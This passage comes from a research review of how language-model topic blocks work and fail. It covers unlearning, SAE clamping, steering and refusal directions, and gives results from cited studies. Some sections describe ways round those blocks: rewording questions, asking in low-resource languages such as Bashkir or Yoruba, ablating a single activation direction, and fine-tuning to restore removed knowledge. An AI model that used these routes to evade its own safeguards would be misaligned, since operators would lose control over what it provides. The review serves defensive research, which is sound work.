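A low score may also mean that a model has lost harmless knowledge, because some test questions don't cover anything dangerous. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that people checked 128 of the WMDP cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 didn't test dangerous knowledge. A model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge would guess on the other 108 and get about 27 right. If it answered the 20 harmless questions as accurately as Zephyr originally answered the whole test, it would get about 9 more right, for a total of 36 out of 128, or 28%. If it answered all 20 correctly, it would score 37%.

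RMU's 28.2% is already at the bottom of this range, and 26.5% is slightly below it. The sample is small, so the exact limit is uncertain. But a fall from 28% to 26% might just as well mean that the model has lost more permitted knowledge.

The forget set and the test also cover the topic differently. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget texts for a keyword from each correct answer. It found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A method that removed only what the forget set contains would therefore do badly on the test. Li and colleagues wanted methods to generalise from a limited sample, so some mismatch is intended, but the forget set doesn't specify how far the removal should extend beyond its examples.

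Tests aimed at a particular unlearned model can find losses that a general benchmark misses. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned one answers badly, even though the forget set doesn't contain the answer. The paper searches for holes both next to the forget set and further away, because each unlearning process leaves its own pattern of them. A later paper on models that also read images, *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), defines holes as losses on harmless inputs whose representations in the model lie next to those of the forget set. Holes of this kind are failures of the internal boundary, and a list of neighbouring school subjects may not include them.

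### Clamping latents

Developers can choose what to remove from a model by inspecting its SAE latents. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried this on two small Gemma models. They discarded latents that were active on more than about 1% of Wikitext tokens, ranked the rest by how often they were active on WMDP's biology forget set, and took the top 10, 20 or 50.

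In a case study, researchers examined one latent that was active on text about evolution, natural selection and mutations. They tested the model on a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. Setting the latent to zero had almost no effect, and the model still gave the correct answer with a probability above 99%. That probability began to fall only when the researchers set the latent to between −10 and −15. At about −20, the model gave a wrong answer with a probability above 99%.

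The arithmetic helps to explain this. If a latent has strength f and direction v, setting it to −k changes the activation from h to

h − (f + k)v.

With f = 5, setting the latent to zero subtracts 5v, which removes only that latent's contribution. Other latents, and the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, may still carry the same information, so the school's plan to set its "weapons" latent to zero might have no effect. Setting the latent to −20 subtracts 25v, which pushes the activation strongly in the opposite direction. Clamping to a negative value is therefore closer to steering than to deletion.

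Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the change to the activations matters. They kept the chosen latents as detectors, but when one became active, they clamped a randomly chosen latent instead. This removed much less knowledge in the newer Gemma model but worked just as well in the older one. In the older model, the chosen latents may have mainly detected biology, and almost any large change to the activations then ruined the answer. Farrell and colleagues describe similar evidence about RMU from Arditi and Chughtai (2024), who recovered much of the lost knowledge by removing a single direction from the activations. To the extent that RMU also works by detecting a topic and then disrupting the model, it will, like conditional steering, overblock anything that triggers the detection.

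Clamping several latents at once removed much of the model's hazardous biology knowledge, but the side effects were similar to RMU's or larger. The researchers measured side effects on ordinary web text and on questions about US history, geography, computer science and human ageing, none of which is close to virology. The latent in the case study represents evolution, which is ordinary school biology, so clamping it would probably damage permitted answers about natural selection. The side-effect tests had no questions that would show this.

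### Clamping only when the topic comes up

Two studies from 2025 reduced the side effects by intervening less often. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) added a gate based on the whole prompt. They chose latents whose average squared activation was much higher on the forget set than on Wikitext. For each prompt, they calculated the share of tokens on which at least one of these latents was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they clamped the latents on every token, and otherwise they did not intervene. They set the threshold so that about 5% of Wikitext passages would exceed it.

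The figures below are for the newer Gemma model. They include only questions that it originally answered correctly in every order of the four options, so it started at 100% on both tests.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Four unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping without a gate | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Clamping with a gate | 29.6% | 99.3% |

The gate clearly protects distant subjects. A history essay that mentions mutation once would have only a few active tokens, so the method would leave it alone. But a permitted question about genetics might have many, and the gate would then open as it does for a question about weapons. The four test subjects were again history, geography, computer science and human ageing. For the cybersecurity version, Muhamed and colleagues replaced computer science with biology, which removed the closest subject from the test.

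Another of their experiments shows that such tests reveal little about the boundary. They chose 20 latents by searching a database of labels for "Biology", without using any forget or retain text. With a suitable threshold, this also beat RMU and the original clamping method. A block aimed at biology as a whole can therefore do well on a benchmark meant to measure the removal of dangerous biology, provided that the permitted questions are about other subjects.

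Muhamed and colleagues ran one test with closely related material. They trained the same small model on the Harry Potter books and a fan encyclopedia about them, then tried to remove only the books. The model's score on questions about the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score on the encyclopedia rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. This is good evidence that the method can separate closely related material when the retain set includes the material to be kept. However, novels and encyclopedias are written very differently, so the gate may have depended partly on style.

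In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) chose latents by comparing dangerous biology with safe biology rather than with Wikitext, which gave them more information about the intended boundary. One of their methods, Clamp Prime, ignores very weak activity. The other, Refusal Clamp, sets a single latent labelled "refusal" to −500 when any of the chosen latents is active.

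| Method | Hazardous biology | Four unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Refusal Clamp had the best combined score by the researchers' own measure, but it also caused the largest loss of general knowledge, about 12% of the model's advantage over guessing. If the latent's label is right, a large negative value should make the model less likely to refuse, so the fall in accuracy more likely comes from the size of the value than from refusals. Khoriaty and colleagues note that they used only Wikitext as the retain set for their RMU models, which may have led RMU to treat all biology as dangerous. They used the same four subjects as Farrell and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show whether using safe biology to choose the latents protected knowledge of safe biology.

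### Protecting permitted requests directly

In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) argues that a model's early and middle layers represent permitted and hazardous requests in the same field similarly because the requests share vocabulary and grammar. Their representations separate mainly in deeper layers, where the model has combined the whole sentence and its purpose becomes clearer. Superposition adds to the problem because a change to weights that several concepts share affects all of them.

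The method collects activations on permitted requests and finds the directions that account for 95% of their average squared length. If the columns of V are those directions, the matrix

P = I − VVᵀ

removes them from any activation. Ronchetti then allows only weight changes of the form ΔW·P. A permitted activation made up entirely of the protected directions becomes zero when P is applied, so the change has no effect on it.

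Protecting permitted requests can leave no room to remove a topic. In the two-number model, protecting the siege and titration questions made it impossible to change the bomb request. Ronchetti found more room in real models, where permitted requests took up an average of 11.7% of the dimensions in the first quarter of the layers and only 8.0% in the last quarter.

But that figure comes from 100 permitted requests, while the unlearning experiments protected 2,076. In another set of measurements, the share rose from 4.0% with 10 requests to 26.6% with 500. Raising the protected portion from 95% to 99% increased it to 59%. Spare dimensions are useful only if they contain a distinctive part of the hazardous requests. Ronchetti notes that the "boundary" in the method's name comes from how the requests were written, not from a measured distance between their activations. The measurements therefore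 don't show directly that the two kinds of request separate in deeper layers.

The requests come from *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark of concepts with both harmful and beneficial uses. Its aim is for unlearning to prevent the harmful use without removing the concept. Ronchetti tested the method on 519 new pairs, each with one hazardous and one permitted request. These are the results when a small added set of weights was trained to make hazardous cybersecurity text less likely:

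| Model | Hazardous requests answered | Permitted requests answered | Hazardous cybersecurity (WMDP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 100% → 100% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 100% → 100% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 99.6% → 99.8% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 100% → 100% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

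Qwen refused most of the hazardous requests it had previously answered and still answered all the permitted ones, which looks close to what an operator would want, but it lost almost none of its hazardous knowledge. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing. This would explain why it did nothing for SmolLM3, which hardly ever refused before. Granite did lose hazardous knowledge, but its MMLU score fell by 20 points, about twice as much as its hazardous-knowledge score.

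A second version of the method, which edits the weights in one step without training, was less successful. It made Gemma answer more hazardous requests, 40.9% instead of 30.6%.

The perfect scores on permitted requests are also weaker evidence than they appear. The models answered nearly all of these requests before the change, and the test counted whether a model answered, not whether the answer was right. When Ronchetti repeated the training on Qwen without the protection, the model still answered every permitted request it had answered before, so the test doesn't show that the protection prevented any damage. Ronchetti didn't compare the method with RMU, so it is unknown whether the method would preserve more knowledge of virology or computer security than RMU does.

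### Dangerous abilities from harmless parts

Even a perfectly placed boundary might not contain a dangerous ability. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which depend on combining many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields. A model that had lost everything about security exploits might still work one out from basic programming concepts. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove those concepts too, which would make the model useless for ordinary software work. On this view, no division of knowledge into topics would avoid both underblocking and overblocking.

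Barez and colleagues add that removing knowledge can make a model less safe, because a model needs to know about software vulnerabilities to recognise and avoid them in new situations. Li and colleagues propose giving approved access to the original model to security professionals and others who need the removed knowledge. This again puts the authorisation check outside the model.

The objection is most persuasive where a capable model can reason its way to the answer, as with much of programming, and less so for facts that reasoning can't supply, such as the result of a laboratory experiment. Similarly, Li and colleagues think that most cybersecurity knowledge serves both attackers and defenders, but that developers could remove the history of bioweapons programmes with little harm to a model's knowledge of general biology.

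Li and colleagues also have some evidence that removing related knowledge removes the more dangerous knowledge too. They had withheld 122 biology questions from the benchmark as too sensitive to publish. After RMU, Zephyr did about as badly on these as on the published ones. But multiple-choice questions mostly test whether a model recognises a fact, not whether it could work out the same result in several steps from what it still knows. Barez and colleagues argue from general principles and don't measure how often models do this.

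The objection matters less for a rule about subjects if the operator can also check the model's replies. If the school's assistant worked out how to make a weapon from the chemistry it was allowed to keep, its reply would still be about weapons, so a monitor that checks replies could block it. Unlearning acts only on the separate pieces of knowledge, before anyone has asked the model to combine them.

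## Does a block hold when the wording or the language changes?

A ban on weapons should apply however a pupil phrases the question. A text filter that searches for "crossbow" would miss "a bow on a wooden stock that shoots short bolts" and the German word "Armbrust". If all three produced the same activations, one block inside the model would catch them all. This is probably the strongest argument for acting on activations instead of text. In practice, activations also change with the wording, and some probes rely heavily on trigger words. A block will hold only if it acts on the part of the representation that stays the same across wordings and languages.

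### One program, many descriptions

Computer programs offer a clear test because researchers can run them to check whether they work as intended. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) asked models to write short programs, such as one that adds up the digits of a number, in ten programming languages. Each prompt described the program and ended with the same closing text. The strongest models stored enough information at those closing tokens to write many of the programs correctly, even when the researchers cut off their access to the description.

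The researchers proposed that the stored values are roughly a sum of separate parts:

Z ≈ Z₀ + Z(function) + Z(language) + Z(strategy).

The function is what the program computes, and the strategy is whether it uses a loop or calls itself. If the formula holds, the difference between "multiply the digits" and "add the digits" should be about the same in Java as in Rust. Christensen and colleagues measured such differences in some languages and added them to the stored values for a prompt in another language. These edits generally had most of the effect of edits based on differences measured in the target language. An older model with little training on code showed no such effect.

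Those experiments never varied the wording of each description, which probably helped the edits work. When the researchers used paraphrases, the edits still usually worked, but less often. The drop was clearest for edits measured in a single programming language, and averaging over several phrasings seemed to reduce it.

A simple calculation shows why averaging might help. Suppose one phrasing gives the edit c + e, where all phrasings share c, and e is specific to that phrasing. Suppose also that every e is r times as long as c, and at right angles to c and to the others. The average over n phrasings then has a cosine similarity to c of

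1 / √(1 + r²/n).

When r = 2, the value is 0.45 for one phrasing, 0.71 for four and 0.89 for sixteen. An edit measured in several programming languages is already an average across those languages, which may be why paraphrasing affected it less.

In a harder test, the researchers measured modifications such as "double the result" on prompts that differed from the target in function, language and wording all at once. The edited program was correct in 48 to 111 of 160 cases, depending on the model, while control edits never produced the intended computation. We can't tell from these rates how much of the shortfall came from wording alone. A refusal might also tolerate more error than a program, which has to be exactly right to pass.

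Models can represent a computation that has no name. Christensen and colleagues showed models a program for an invented algorithm, then copied the values the models had stored while reading it into a prompt that asked for a different programming language and contained no example. The models could then write the algorithm in many other programming languages. This is encouraging for blocking requests that describe a topic without naming it, but a block on crossbows would also need the description to produce activations similar to those the name produces.

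The choice of models limits these results. The researchers picked models that store the task information at the end of the prompt. The same edits largely failed on Mistral Small 3.2, which may store it elsewhere.

### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

Averaging helps less if different inputs need different directions. Braun steered Llama 2 7B, an older chatbot, towards 36 behaviours and tested it on questions with two possible answers, such as taking 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each behaviour, Braun built a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. On average, steering made the intended answer more likely, but it made that answer less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

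A shortage of examples doesn't explain these reversals. For most behaviours, a vector built from 100 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to one built from 500. Changing the training prompts didn't solve the problem either. Braun tried seven formats, combining instructions, worked examples and ready-made answers in different ways. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet no format was clearly better than the rest. Mostly the same behaviours were easy to steer across formats, but the individual questions that responded varied much more.

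Two properties of the training activations predicted how reliable a vector would be. One was how closely the differences from individual questions pointed in the same direction as their average, v. If the individual differences all have length L, their average cosine similarity to v is

|v| / L.

For the behaviours easiest to steer, L was about twice the length of v, which implies an average cosine of roughly 0.5. For the hardest, L was more than four times the length of v, so the average cosine was below 0.25. By the overlap formula, a push of 8 along v for one of these hardest behaviours moves a typical question less than 2 along that question's own direction.

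The other predictor was how well the activations for the two answers separate along the steering vector:

d′ = |m₁ − m₀| / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2).

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector, and s₁² and s₀² are their variances. Behaviours with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. An operator can calculate both measures before steering.

Trained classifiers separated the two answers almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because Braun measured the separation on the classifiers' own training data, 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions. With so many dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of that size.

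Braun's questions differ in content as well as wording, and they concern behaviours rather than topics, so a school can't use the reversal rates to estimate how often rewording one question would get past its block. But a vector's average effect is a poor guide to its effect on any single input.

### Refusal in other languages

Translation changes almost every word of a request while keeping its meaning. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful requests from English into 13 languages. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B answered 2% of the requests in English, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba.

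The researchers then built a refusal vector from English requests and added it to the activations for every prompt. In the three models tested, the share of harmful requests answered fell to nearly zero in most languages. Vectors built from German or Thai worked about as well, and the refusal directions from different languages were roughly parallel. Yoruba was the exception. With the English vector added, Gemma 2 9B still answered 28% of harmful requests in Yoruba, down from 58%.

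Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested three more languages on Qwen 2.5 14B, again with a vector built from English. The last column shows the silhouette score, which measures how well harmful and harmless requests separate in the model's activations. The score is near 0 when the two groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. English scored 0.36.

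| Language | Harmful requests answered before | After adding the vector | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 0.07 |

The refusal direction for Belarusian was close to the English one, while those for Bashkir and Tajik diverged from it. The figures may overstate how much help the model gave, because any reply that wasn't a refusal, even a garbled one, counted as an answer.

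Wang and colleagues and Ivanova steered every request, whereas conditional steering uses a gate to decide which requests to steer. In Bashkir the model still answered 41% of the harmful requests, so at that steering strength, even a gate that identified every harmful request would not have stopped the model from answering them.

The separation scores suggest that a gate would make more mistakes outside English, though neither study tested one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 to 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. But the score is only a rough guide. Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, even though the model answered most harmful requests in Yoruba and few in German.

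A language can also shift every score by the same amount. If translating a request adds a fixed vector l to its activation a, a linear probe's score becomes

w·(a + l) = w·a + w·l.

In the invented two-number model, the probe with weights (1, 1) and threshold 4 gave the bomb request a score of 6 and the siege question a score of 3. If translation lowers every score by 2.5, the scores become 3.5 and 0.5, so the bomb request gets through. A separate threshold of 1.5 for that language would restore the boundary. But if translation also makes the groups overlap more, no threshold can undo the added overlap.

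The shift would be zero if the language's direction were at right angles to the probe's. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (*When Language Representations Interact*, 2026) found that directions for different pairs of languages are largely separate, with more overlap between related languages. French and Spanish text also separated clearly along directions involving either language, but hardly at all along a male–female direction. This suggests that language needn't interfere with other concepts, but the study covered only eight European languages and didn't test the kinds of topics operators block.

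### Removed facts in other words

Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, come closer to testing a topic block directly. They taught Llama 3.1 8B facts about events after its release, in ten languages, and then tried to remove half of them. They matched each topic to be removed with a related topic to be kept. For example, the model might have to forget Hurricane Helene but remember Hurricane Milton, another storm from the same season. They applied six unlearning methods in one language at a time, and tested every fact with the original question and three rewordings.

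Rewording a question rarely brought back a removed fact. Average scores on reworded questions about these facts were between 3.7 percentage points lower and 1.6 points higher than on the originals. Rewording had a larger effect on facts the model should have kept, with gaps of up to 20.7 points in the language used for unlearning. Testing only the original questions would therefore underestimate overblocking. Some of the gap may predate the unlearning, because the model had learned each fact from only one wording in each language.

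A block can hold on average but fail for some wordings. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that some paraphrased questions drew the correct answer when the original no longer did. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses SimNPO, one of the methods Shao and colleagues tested, and compares types of English rewording before and after unlearning. After unlearning, rewordings that changed a modal verb, such as "can" or "might", made the correct answer more likely than other types did in 68% of comparisons. The figure was 78% before unlearning, so SimNPO didn't create this advantage.

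### Removed facts in other languages

Translation caused larger errors than rewording. The table gives Shao and colleagues' average scores for the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the correct answers less likely, and gradient difference also trains it on the facts to keep. NPO and SimNPO are gentler ways of making the removed answers less likely.

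| Model | Removed facts, same language | Removed facts, other languages | Neighbouring facts, same language | Neighbouring facts, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Never taught the removed facts | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
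| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Shao and colleagues call the forgetting incomplete because scores on removed facts are higher in other languages than in the one used for unlearning. But even these higher scores are below 0.21, the score of a model that never learned the facts. On average, overblocking is the bigger error. NPO and SimNPO preserved neighbouring facts almost perfectly in the language used for unlearning, but lost nearly half of the score on those facts in other languages. This is probably because the examples of what to keep were all in one language, so training did nothing to protect the same facts in the others. General damage to the model also contributed, as NPO reduced accuracy on a multilingual reading test from 81% to 57%.

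The averages also obscure some serious failures to remove facts across languages. After unlearning in Bengali with gradient difference, the model still scored 0.52 on the removed facts in English, while unlearning in English left a score of only 0.01 in Bengali. The researchers also tried to remove facts in only one language, as an operator with different rules for different countries might want. All six methods failed because the facts largely disappeared in every language.

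Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues found much more underblocking in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026). They taught Qwen 2.5 7B facts about 200 fictitious authors in one language, then trained it to say it didn't know the answers to questions about two of them. The table shows how scores out of 100 changed when they asked about those two in the language they had used to teach the facts.

| Language of teaching and questions | Score before | Unlearned in the same language | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in Chinese |
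|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | – | −7 |
| Chinese | 82 | −77 | 0 | – |
| German | 90 | −86 | −41 | −3 |
| Russian | 95 | −90 | −10 | −6 |
| Turkish | 99 | −95 | −55 | −17 |

Unlearning in English carried over best to German and Turkish, which share its alphabet, and not at all to Chinese. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) also finds partial transfer between related languages such as English and French. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) finds that some facts NPO had made unreachable in one language were still reachable in languages left out of the unlearning.

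The amount of material removed may explain why the two main studies found opposite errors. Xiang and colleagues removed 1% of what they had taught and saw very little change in the facts they meant to keep, while Shao and colleagues removed half. A light intervention may fail to remove the topic in other languages, and a heavy one may damage neighbouring topics in those languages. But the studies also used different models and training methods, which could explain the difference instead.

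The model often understood questions in languages it couldn't answer in. Before any unlearning, the model that had learned the facts in English scored 11 when asked in German, but its score rose by 61 points when the researchers told it to reply in English. Its activations for the same question in two languages also stayed similar until the late layers, where it prepares to write in a particular language. Unlearning mostly changed those late layers and seemed to suppress the knowledge without erasing it. A probe on the middle layers might therefore work across languages better than this kind of unlearning, though Xiang and colleagues didn't test one.

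## Can the internal boundary be moved to where the operator wants it?

Probes, steering and most unlearning are applied after training has arranged the model's concepts. Training a probe on matched pairs doesn't change this arrangement, and neither does removing a steering vector's overlap with refusal. Developers can also try to change the model itself so that the blocked topic is easier to separate.

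Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether this would help. They varied the model and kept the data and unlearning method the same, whereas earlier studies of entanglement had varied the data or the method.

### Keeping biology in one part of the model

They varied the model with selective gradient masking. In ordinary training, a model predicts the next token, and the training program calculates how changing each weight would have improved the prediction. These calculated changes are called gradients. Masking sets some gradients to zero for a given piece of text, so the corresponding weights don't learn from it.

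The researchers trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles contain about 3.7% of the tokens. In each layer, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology, along with one of the 32 attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. The training program then handled text in three ways:

- For biology articles, the whole model made the prediction, but only the reserved weights learned from it.
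- For a random 10% of other articles, the program switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them.
- For the remaining articles, training was normal and every weight could learn.

The study compared six models with 254 million parameters each. One was trained without masking, and the others with masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training, or for all of it. Three measures of the final layer's activations showed that biology separated further from other subjects as masking increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the models were closer to two groups than to a smooth progression.

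### Less damage for the same amount of forgetting

Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to each model, leaving the reserved weights in place. Weighted gradient ascent makes biology text less likely, especially the tokens the model predicts most confidently. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the text to keep while pushing all the weights away from their original values. RMU disrupts activations on the text to be forgotten.

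They compared the damage to other text at the point where each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.4 multiplies the typical probability by e^(−0.4), or about 0.67, a drop of about a third.

The table shows how much less damage the most separated models suffered than the model without masking.

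| Unlearning method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |
| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower |

Both weight-divergence results are uncertain because the error ranges overlap. The last column is the harder test because its subjects are closest to biology and none of the methods trained on them. The fourfold reduction with weighted gradient ascent is therefore good evidence that separating a topic can reduce overblocking of neighbouring topics.

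RMU's improvement matters less in practice because RMU already did about a hundred times less damage to unrelated subjects than weight divergence did. The model with only 20% masking also did about as well under RMU as the most separated models, which doesn't fit a simple link between separation and damage.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed more than entanglement. For example, it concentrates biology knowledge in a small group of weights, which could make the knowledge easier to remove even if its representations overlapped with others as much as before. The researchers also trained only one model at each level of masking, so repeating each unlearning run five times doesn't show how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

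The topic was all of biology, so the experiment doesn't show whether masking could separate dangerous virology from the introductory virology that RMU damaged.

### Deleting the reserved part

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) originally developed selective gradient masking to remove knowledge directly. It refines the method in *Gradient Routing*, which adds components to a model, directs the unwanted material to them during training and then deletes them. Selective gradient masking instead reserves existing components for that material and sets their weights to zero after training.

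They also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared it with models trained without certain articles. A weak filter left out only biology articles, while a strict one also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

At any given level of performance on other subjects, the masked model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model, as intended. Its final performance on the neighbouring subjects was better than that of the model trained without text on those subjects, but worse than that of the model whose training data left out only biology. On general subjects, the masked model performed like an ordinary model with about 5% less training.

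Some of the loss in neighbouring subjects may be unavoidable. The weakly filtered model was trained on every medical article but still predicted text on these subjects worse than a model trained on everything. Knowledge of biology helps a model predict medical text, so removing biology will make it somewhat worse at medicine however it represents the two subjects internally.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much biology text it took to restore the lost performance:

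| How biology was removed | Biology tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Masking | 92 million |

RMU seems to have left much of the knowledge in the model, whereas masking removed it about as thoroughly as never training on it. The difference matters most when users can download the model and train it further, which a pupil using a school's assistant can't do.

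These models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, which doesn't show whether a larger model would answer a particular question.

### Different knowledge for different users

Masking can also help with rules about authorisation. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with a separate module for each sensitive topic, which a provider can switch on or off without retraining. If the school's model had a module for the chemistry of explosives, the provider could leave it on for the chemistry teacher and off for pupils, though the school would still need to check who was asking.

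They tested this on a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language. Switching a module off removed its subject nearly as well as leaving that subject's text out of training. With four modules, one training run gives 16 combinations, each of which would otherwise need its own model. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, the larger ones fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subject.

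In a smaller experiment with children's stories, a model kept much of its ability to predict stories about deadlines after the module for them was switched off. It scored 0.61, meaning it predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. A model trained without those stories scored 0.65, so switching off the module removed at least as much ability as leaving them out of training. The model had learned most of what it needed to predict them from the other stories.

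A school that wanted the model to refuse rather than answer poorly would still need a gate or an instruction. The score for general text combines web pages, code and scientific papers, so it might not show damage to a neighbouring subject such as immunology.

Roland and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied it to its production models. The researchers have also not yet worked out how to train a modular model to follow instructions, which a chatbot needs to do.

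### Naming the concept before answering

Masking has to begin while a model is acquiring its knowledge, but developers can fine-tune an existing model. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced concept concentration (COCA), which trains a model to reason about a harmful request, name the concepts involved, check whether any are unsafe and only then refuse.

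The training data had 10,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary ones. GPT-4o rewrote the refusals to include the reasoning steps. For instance, the new reply to a request about evading the police first lists "evading law enforcement" as an unsafe concept. The researchers expected this to make harmful and harmless requests easier to separate with a flat boundary.

They compared the rewritten data with the original refusals, using a fine-tuning method that learns vectors to add to the outputs of attention heads. They tested the models on six kinds of disguised harmful request unlike the training examples. The share of requests answered fell from 44.9% to 10.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 40.0% to 16.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's average score on maths and coding tests hardly changed.

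Wrongful refusals also fell. Qwen refused 32.8% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts after training on the original data and still refused 21.2% (53 prompts) after training on the rewritten data. As with probes, matched pairs would better test whether the model answers permitted questions on the same topic.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from a change in the internal boundary. A two-dimensional plot of Llama's activations shows clearer separation after the new training. But the model also writes out its reasoning before replying, which could help it decide even if its representation of the request stayed the same. The content of the reasoning seems to matter, because all six kinds of disguised request succeeded more often when the researchers replaced the specific concepts with one general phrase about ethical violations.

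Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that, except in simple linear cases, no method can perfectly remove a harmful concept while keeping harmless information. According to their theorem, removing all information about harm distorts the activations more than replacing every activation with the same average would. The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the weapons score and the instructions score in the invented two-number model vary independently. Replacing every weapons score with the average removes all information about weapons, leaves the instructions score intact, and causes less distortion than replacing both. Removing a concept necessarily destroys other information only when the two are related.

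*Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, a later version of the paper, repeats the claim that perfect removal is infeasible in the general case. The practical results don't depend on that claim.

An operator could adapt the method by listing "weapons" as the concept to name and refuse. But the training data would also need questions about sieges and nitrogen compounds labelled as permitted, or the model might learn to refuse whenever it detected a connection with weapons.

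Adding more refusals to the training data can make wrongful refusals more common. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, they rose from 63% to 84% as the share of safety examples grew from 0% to 40%. The activations also began to vary mostly along a few directions. Penalizing this concentration during training reduced wrongful refusals by more than 35 percentage points, with no loss on general benchmarks. *Just Enough Shifts* (Dabas, Chen and colleagues) also uses activation patterns to guide fine-tuning against wrongful refusals. Neither method is designed to draw a boundary around a topic the operator chooses.

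### Steering by task

An operator can also keep the weights unchanged and choose a different steering vector for each task. Maskey and colleagues found that the directions for over-refusal differ between tasks, so a vector made for one task can be weaker than a shared one.

*SafeConstellations* (2025), also by Maskey and colleagues, uses this idea. The method identifies the task from the path the model's activations take from layer to layer. If the model often over-refuses on that task, the method moves the activations towards the path they take when the model answers. This reduced over-refusals by up to 73% with little effect on the model's general usefulness.

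This directly tests nearby permitted requests, since the tasks are legitimate but involve text that sounds dangerous. However, the model should refuse some tasks even when it recognises them. A pupil could ask for a translation of bomb-making instructions, and steering the model towards answering translation requests might make it comply. The school would need examples of translations to refuse as well as translations to allow.

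### Giving a concept a fixed place

Before training a model, developers could also decide where it will represent a concept. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tried this in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, using a small network that compresses a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstructs it. They wanted to remove red without affecting other colours.

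The network scales each colour's numbers to form a vector z of length 1. For examples labelled as red, training adds a penalty of

1 − z·v,

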